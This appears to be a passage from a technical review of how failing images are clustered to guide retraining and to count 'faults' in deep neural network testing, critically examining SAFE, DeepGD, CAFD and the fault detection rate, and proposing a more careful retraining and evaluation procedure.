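If a cause is absent from the test failures, there are no core points for selecting images that show it. Attaoui and colleagues accept this, arguing that such images would not improve accuracy on the test set. SAFE has no maximum distance, so it could still select one if a cluster has no closer candidates. Failures that DBSCAN leaves as noise have no core points either, so a rare cause can end up with no cluster for the engineer to inspect and no images for retraining.

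Random selection does not depend on known failures. If a cause of error affects 5% of the images in the improvement set, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.95³⁰). Choosing 30 of the 150 retraining images this way seems worthwhile. The random images also give an unbiased estimate of how often the network fails on new data, which images chosen based on known failures cannot.

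UMAP can place an unfamiliar image in the middle of a cluster, because it puts each new image near the most similar images it was fitted on, even if they are not very similar. An engineer who clusters with UMAP should therefore measure the distances for selection in the original features. The accuracy figures above come from SAFE's PCA pipeline, and replacing PCA with UMAP could change which images SAFE selects.

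### Later work on targeted retraining

*MedQ-Engine* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid reusing the test set. The researchers retrained language models that answer questions about the quality of medical images. They looked for failures in a development set of about 2,000 samples and measured accuracy on a separate benchmark. The development set, the benchmark and the pool of about a million new images came from different patients and scanning sessions. The researchers also checked for duplicate images across the three.

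The method clusters the persistent failures and retrieves new images similar to the centre of each cluster. It gives more of the budget to question types with high error rates, removes near-duplicates, and looks for new failures after each round of retraining. With 10,000 training samples, one model's accuracy rose from 60.08% to 78.16%, compared with 68.70% for random sampling.

This is better evidence for targeted selection than SAFE's experiments provide, but the 9.46-point lead does not come from selection alone, because the random version also lacked the method's other components, such as expert review of the labels. Removing only the adaptive sampling reduced accuracy by 3.29 points, to 74.87%. The models were also much larger than SAFE's classifiers and did a different task.

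Some teams may not need new images. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives more weight during retraining to existing images that resemble known failures. This improved an object detector's results on bicycles more than ordinary retraining on all the bicycle images did. Reweighting is an easy option to try first, but it cannot add situations that the training set lacks.

Generated images can fill such gaps. Fahmy and colleagues use SEDE's rules about simulator settings to produce new training images, and report accuracy gains of up to 18 percentage points. Simulated images may look too artificial, so *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) uses a generative network to make them more realistic. In two case studies with a network that labels regions of an image, retraining on these images improved accuracy more than the alternatives.

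*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits real training images instead. If a network does badly on people with red hair and few training images show them, an image generator changes the hair colour in existing photographs and keeps the label. A vision-language model then checks that the edit worked and that the label still applies. Xu and colleagues report fewer errors on rare cases without new ones elsewhere, but they find the failures and measure the improvement on the same validation set, which is also a weakness of SAFE's results.

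In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) try to predict groups of errors beyond the validation set, which could help with causes that don't appear in any test image. An engineer should treat these predictions as suggestions for images to collect or simulate, and check that the network fails on those images before retraining on them.

### A safer retraining procedure

An engineer can keep SAFE's basic idea and change the procedure around it.

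1. Divide the labelled images into a training set, a development set for finding failures and a final test set. Keep all images of one person, vehicle or recording session in the same set.
2. Cluster the development failures and inspect them before buying labels. Set aside clusters that need a new output class or a better sensor.
3. Remove near-duplicates from the improvement set, including copies of images in the development and final test sets.
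4. Divide most of the budget according to how often each confirmed cause occurs and how dangerous it is. Spread the selection within each cluster, and keep about a fifth of the budget for random images.
5. Retrain three copies of the network for the same number of steps, one with the selected images, one with an equal number of random images and one with the old data alone. Repeat each several times with different random seeds.
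6. Compare them on the final test set, both overall and for each known failure scenario, and count the images that the original network classified correctly but a retrained one gets wrong.

If the team plans several rounds, it should use the development set to guide them and keep the final test set for the end. Otherwise the test set gradually becomes another development set.

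## Counting clusters as faults

Researchers also use clusters of failing images to compare methods of choosing which images to label. Comparing the methods by the number of failures they find can mislead, because a hundred failures may share one cause, and the hundredth then adds little to the first. In ordinary software testing, researchers instead count faults, the distinct defects that cause the failures. A neural network has no faulty line of code to count, so Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, cluster the failing images and count each cluster as one fault.

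They wanted to know whether test sets with more varied images expose more faults than test sets that activate more of a network's neurons. They first measured the share of images that the network got wrong, and found no significant correlation with either property. They suspected that redundant failures had distorted the result, so they switched to counting clusters. That reason is sensible, but a measure introduced after another showed no significant correlation needs good independent support.

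### How the count works

The procedure resembles SAFE's, with a few important differences.

1. Run the network on both its training images and its test images, and collect the failures from both.
2. Extract 512 features per image with VGG-16 and rescale each feature to between 0 and 1.
3. Add two more numbers to each vector, one for the true class and one for the class that the network predicted.
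4. Reduce the vectors with UMAP and cluster them with HDBSCAN.
5. Try more than 500 combinations of settings for each network, and choose one by its silhouette, its DBCV score and manual inspection.
6. Delete the noise points and count the clusters.

The third step uses only the network's outputs, so the method is still black-box. This step helps separate images that look alike but are misclassified in different ways. It can also split images whose errors have the same cause. If blur makes a network misread all ten digits, the blurred images have ten different true classes and may form ten or more clusters. With ten classes, there are 90 ways to mistake one class for another, and the published fault counts, between 85 and 187, are roughly similar in size.

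| Network and images | Failures, training / test | Test failures left as noise | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 8,055 / 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 9,754 / 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| LeNet-4, clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 5,636 / 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| 12-layer network, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,173 / 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| ResNet-20, photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2,191 / 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
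| LeNet-5, house numbers (SVHN) | 151 / 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

The 12-layer network has the fewest failures but the most "faults". Photographs vary more than handwritten digits, so the number of "faults" probably reflects the variety of the images as well as the condition of the network.

The first row also shows why a cluster may not be a separate defect. This LeNet-5 classifies 87.85% of the digits correctly, while a LeNet-5 that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same kind of data reached 98.68%, or about 132 failures in 10,000 images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues later explained that they had deliberately trained some of their networks slightly less well than they could have, to leave room for improvement. Better training might therefore remove most of the failures behind the 85 clusters, and an engineer would call that fixing one defect. The clusters may still correspond to different failure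 scenarios, which are not the same as defects.

The clustering labelled between 3% and 9% of the test failures as noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting these failures leads to an underestimate of the number of faults. They consider this acceptable because frequent failures matter more, but that is doubtful for a safety analysis.

There were too many images to inspect individually, so much of the manual inspection relied on feature heatmaps. Each row is a failing image, each column is a feature, and the colour gives the feature's value. HUDD's heatmaps instead show how much each neuron contributed to an output. Most of the final clusters showed similar colours down each column, which the researchers took as evidence of shared characteristics that might have caused the failures. But the algorithm grouped the images by those features, so matching columns show that the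 clustering worked as intended and would also appear in a cluster of harmless sunglasses pictures.

### Fault detection rate

The fault detection rate turns the cluster count into a score for a set of selected images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *DeepGD*, define it as

FDR = (faults that the selected images expose) / min(number of selected images, total number of faults)

A set exposes a fault if it contains at least one failing image from the corresponding cluster. The denominator is the largest number of faults the set could expose, given that each image belongs to at most one cluster.

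Suppose that a network's failures form 12 clusters and that two methods each select 20 images, 10 of which are failures. Both methods have a misprediction rate of 50%. If the first method's failures come from 2 clusters and the second's from 8, their fault detection rates are 2/12 (17%) and 8/12 (67%). Labeling the second set reveals four times as many situations in which the network fails, for the same number of images, provided that the clusters really are distinct.

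Rates at different budgets are not directly comparable, because the denominator changes. DeepGD, the selection method that the 2023 paper introduces, scored 59% on the 12-layer network with 100 images (59 of a possible 100 faults) and 57% with 300 (about 107 of 187). The score fell although the number of exposed faults almost doubled. The formula also requires the total number of faults, which nobody knows until all the images have labels, so the rate is useful for research, but an engineer could not compute it while deciding what to label.

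The table gives the rates for 100 selected images. Gini and MaxP both use the network's output probabilities to choose images it is unsure about. ATS also selects for variety in those probabilities. DeepGD uses a genetic algorithm to find a set of images that scores high on both Gini uncertainty and geometric diversity, which is the squared volume spanned by the images' feature vectors.

| Network and images | Random | Gini | MaxP | ATS | DeepGD |
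|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 13% | 34% | 35% | 36% | 40% |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 12% | 28% | 41% | 40% | 42% |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 39% | 39% | 32% | 39% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 14% | 54% | 55% | 53% | 59% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 11% | 56% | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 11% | 43% | 43% | 44% | 47% |

DeepGD had the highest rate or tied for it on every network, but its average lead over the next best method was only about 2 points. Random selection was far behind, mainly because it finds few failures. The 12-layer network fails on 17% of its test images, so 100 random images contain about 17 failures. These exposed 14 faults on average, so nearly every failure counted as a new fault. The fault detection rate was supposed to replace the misprediction rate, but with so many clusters and so few failures, the two measure nearly the same thing in a random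 sample.

### Retraining on one cluster at a time

The main evidence that clusters correspond to faults comes from retraining. Aghababaeyan and colleagues took one cluster, added a random 85% of its images to the original training set, and retrained the network. They then tested it on the remaining 15% of that cluster and on all the other clusters. The original network had misclassified all of these test images. If the images in a cluster share a fault, retraining should correct a larger share of the held-out 15% than of the images in other clusters.

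They did this for the ten largest clusters of two networks, with five random splits per cluster. The 12-layer network's accuracy rose to 64.6% on the held-out images and 27.7% on the other clusters. (The paper gives 66.64% for the first figure, but its ten individual results average 64.64%.) ResNet-20's accuracy rose to 69% and 29.8%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with three randomly chosen clusters for each of four data sets.

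| Data | Same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 67% | 21% |
| Road images for steering (Udacity) | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps, harmful or harmless (AndroZoo) | 81% | 32% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 79% | 16% |

Choosing clusters at random is better than choosing the largest ones, which may be unusually easy to repair, but twelve clusters are still very few. The gap is large in every case, which is good evidence that the images in a cluster share something that affects the network's behavior. It also supports choosing retraining images by cluster. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault, but this does not follow from the gap.

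The comparison averages over all the other clusters, so it could hide a few that share a cause with the test cluster. Suppose that each of the 12-layer network's ten test clusters shared its cause with five others, and that retraining brought those five to the same 64.6% accuracy. Five clusters among the other 186 would raise the average by only about one point, from 26.7% to the published 27.7%. The result is therefore compatible with six clusters per cause. Listing the accuracy for each of the other clusters, starting with the nearest, would be much more informative.

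A second problem is that training on an image usually helps most with similar images. A researcher could take a cluster with a single cause, split it in half in feature space, and retrain on 85% of one half. The rest of that half would probably improve more than the other half because its images are closer to the new training images. By Zhang and colleagues' rule, the halves would then count as two faults.

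The class labels widen the gap further. If a cluster consists of cats that the network classified as dogs, the added images make the network more likely to predict "cat", which helps with the held-out cats but not with a misclassified lorry. A fairer comparison would use other clusters with the same true and predicted class.

The accuracy on other clusters also needs a baseline. For the 12-layer network, it stayed between 27.1% and 28.6% whichever cluster the researchers added. They suggest that fixing one fault partly fixes related ones, but a figure this steady may come from retraining itself, since any changed answer on a misclassified image could be correct. Averaging over 186 clusters would also keep the figure steady. As with SAFE's retraining results, a control retrained on only the old data would show how much of the accuracy comes from retraining alone.

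### The 2026 studies

Zhang and colleagues measure fault detection in two ways, by counting clusters and by counting mispredictions. They compare 15 selection methods at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs, in 30 settings that involve 13 networks. In many settings, half of the test inputs come from a shifted distribution, such as blurred images, newer apps or adversarial inputs (altered slightly to fool the network). They also score how useful each method's selected inputs are for estimating overall accuracy and guiding retraining.

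They report that the type of shift made no clear difference to how well the methods performed. Results for fault detection and accuracy estimation were largely stable across budgets, unlike those for retraining. The best methods for fault detection took longer to run. Methods that favour varied inputs estimated accuracy best, ahead of methods designed for that purpose.

The clustering pipeline differs by data type. On film reviews, the average of silhouette and DBCV was 0.92 with features from the language model RoBERTa, 0.43 with ELECTRA and 0.11 with BERT. DBSCAN scored 0.92 and HDBSCAN 0.89, so the choice between them mattered little there but a great deal on apps. The image pipeline used ResNet-50 instead of VGG-16, which Attaoui and colleagues recommend.

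Zhang and colleagues also compared feature heatmaps from their best and poorer pipelines, and only the clusters from the best pipelines had uniform columns. This comparison is circular in the same way as the earlier inspection, and the heatmaps show only one randomly chosen cluster from each pipeline.

The pipelines were chosen using failures from the original, unshifted test sets. Shifted sets could split a single fault into more clusters. The corrupted road images, for example, contain 15 kinds of degradation, such as noise, blur and weather effects. If each kind forms its own cluster, a network that performs badly on poor images in general would seem to have 15 faults. That number may be right for listing failure scenarios but far too high for counting defects.

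*CAFD* uses the cluster count to evaluate a new selection method based on vision-language concepts. The method uses CLIP to match each training image with its ten closest concepts in a list drawn from Visual Genome, a large database of described pictures. It then estimates how likely the network is to fail when a concept is present, which it calls the concept failure ratio. Roughly, if the network fails on 30 of the 200 training images that match "snow", the ratio for snow is 15%. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) combines the ratios for an unlabelled image's concepts with the network's outputs, uncertainty scores and distances between images. The method uses this model to rank the unlabelled images by how likely they are to reveal faults.

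The ratio accounts for successes, unlike clusters of failures alone. But it comes from the training set, where a well-fitted network makes few errors. The method is also white-box, because it translates the tested network's internal representation into CLIP's feature space to avoid running CLIP on every new image.

In experiments with three networks and five competing methods, *CAFD* reports an average improvement of 18.3% in fault detection rate. With budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of the images, it improved on the second-best method by an average of 10% to 19%, depending on the data set. Ranking the whole ImageNet test set took about 840 seconds. The comparison leaves out DeepGD because an earlier study found that DeepGD became much less efficient on data sets of that size.

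*CAFD* reuses the code and settings of Aghababaeyan and colleagues to count faults. This may work less well on ImageNet, because VGG-16 learned its features by sorting ImageNet pictures into categories. Clusters of these features are likely to follow those categories, so a single cause that affects many kinds of object would count as many faults.

### How splitting changes the comparison

In the planted-cause experiments, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN produced about six clusters per covered cause. At that ratio, the 12-layer network's 187 faults would shrink to about 30. But no single factor can correct the counts, because the ratio was nearly ten on the head-pose images and below five on the other five networks together.

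Aghababaeyan and colleagues also use HDBSCAN, which did badly after UMAP in those experiments, perhaps because it merged causes. Their added class features and careful tuning may have reduced the merging, but nobody has tested their exact procedure on planted causes. Their fault counts could be too high if single faults were split across clusters, too low if faults were merged or discarded as noise, or about right if these errors cancel.

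An inflated total matters because it lowers some methods' scores by a larger proportion than others', since some causes split into more clusters. Suppose a network has four causes of failure. Darkness splits into six clusters and the other three causes form one cluster each, which makes nine clusters. Two methods each select ten images, six of which are failures.

| Method | Failures found | Rate by cluster | Rate by cause |
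|---|---|---|---|
| A | One from each of the six darkness clusters | 6/9 = 67% | 1/4 = 25% |
| B | Three from one darkness cluster, one from each other cause | 4/9 = 44% | 4/4 = 100% |

Counting clusters reverses the ranking of the methods. Even if every cause split into the same number of clusters, the count would obscure the difference between the methods, because several failures with one cause could each be counted as a new fault.

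Splitting one cause into several clusters is particularly likely to favour DeepGD, which selects images that are far apart in VGG-16's feature space. The clusters are found in a space derived from the same features, so DeepGD can pick images from many clusters of a single broad cause and have each cluster counted as a separate fault. The same concern applies to the earlier finding that varied test sets expose more faults, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues also computed diversity from VGG-16 features. They found a significant positive correlation between geometric diversity and fault count in all 30 of their combinations of network and test-set size, compared with 18 of 210 for measures of neuron activity.

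They did check for a related problem, that the fault clusters might merely repeat the general structure of the data. They clustered the whole test set, including correctly classified images, and asked whether samples that covered more of those clusters also covered more faults. They found no significant positive correlation on either of the two networks they tried, which makes this problem less likely. The check does not remove the shared features, though. That would require counting the faults with a different encoder, such as DINOv2.

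Evidence that doesn't depend on clusters also supports DeepGD. Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained each network with 300 images selected by each method, then measured accuracy on altered copies of the test images, such as rotated or blurred ones. DeepGD gave the largest gain on all six networks, beating the next best method by between 0.07 points (on clothing) and 2.74 points (for LeNet-5 on handwritten digits). Its selections are therefore probably useful, but this doesn't show that they expose more distinct causes.

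### Merging clusters and varying the settings

In the example with four causes, merging the six darkness clusters would restore the correct ranking, but it is hard to decide which clusters to merge without knowing the causes. People could describe each cluster and merge those with the same description, but in the study by Johnson and colleagues, three people who described the same group of images often disagreed.

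Retraining offers a more objective rule. Two neighbouring clusters can count as one fault if retraining on each repairs the other about as well as it repairs the held-out images from its own cluster. For 187 clusters with five repeats each, this requires 935 training runs, which is feasible for a small digit classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large network. Small clusters are also a problem, because 15% of a cluster of 15 images is only about two images. The researcher should decide which clusters to merge before looking at the selection methods' scores.

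Reporting the fault detection rate for several clusterings instead of one takes less work. A researcher can cut HDBSCAN's tree at different levels and compute every method's rate with, say, 30, 60, 120 and 187 faults. The 500 combinations of settings that Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried could be used the same way, since some of the rejected ones probably scored almost as well as the winner. Coarser clusterings will merge some real causes, so none of these numbers is the true one, but the important thing is whether the methods rank in the same order in every clustering.

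DeepGD's average lead of 2 points at a budget of 100 images amounts to about two clusters, which is small enough that a different clustering could easily erase it. The DeepGD paper's statistical test compares the methods across 18 combinations of network and budget, but it does not rule this out, because all three budgets for a network use the same clusters.

A test with planted causes would avoid the problem, since the researcher can count the causes directly. Each selection method would choose from a pool in which some images are blurred, some dark and some partly covered, and its score would be the share of the planted causes that appear among the failures it finds. The researcher could also compute the cluster-based rate on the same selections to see how often the two measures rank the methods differently.
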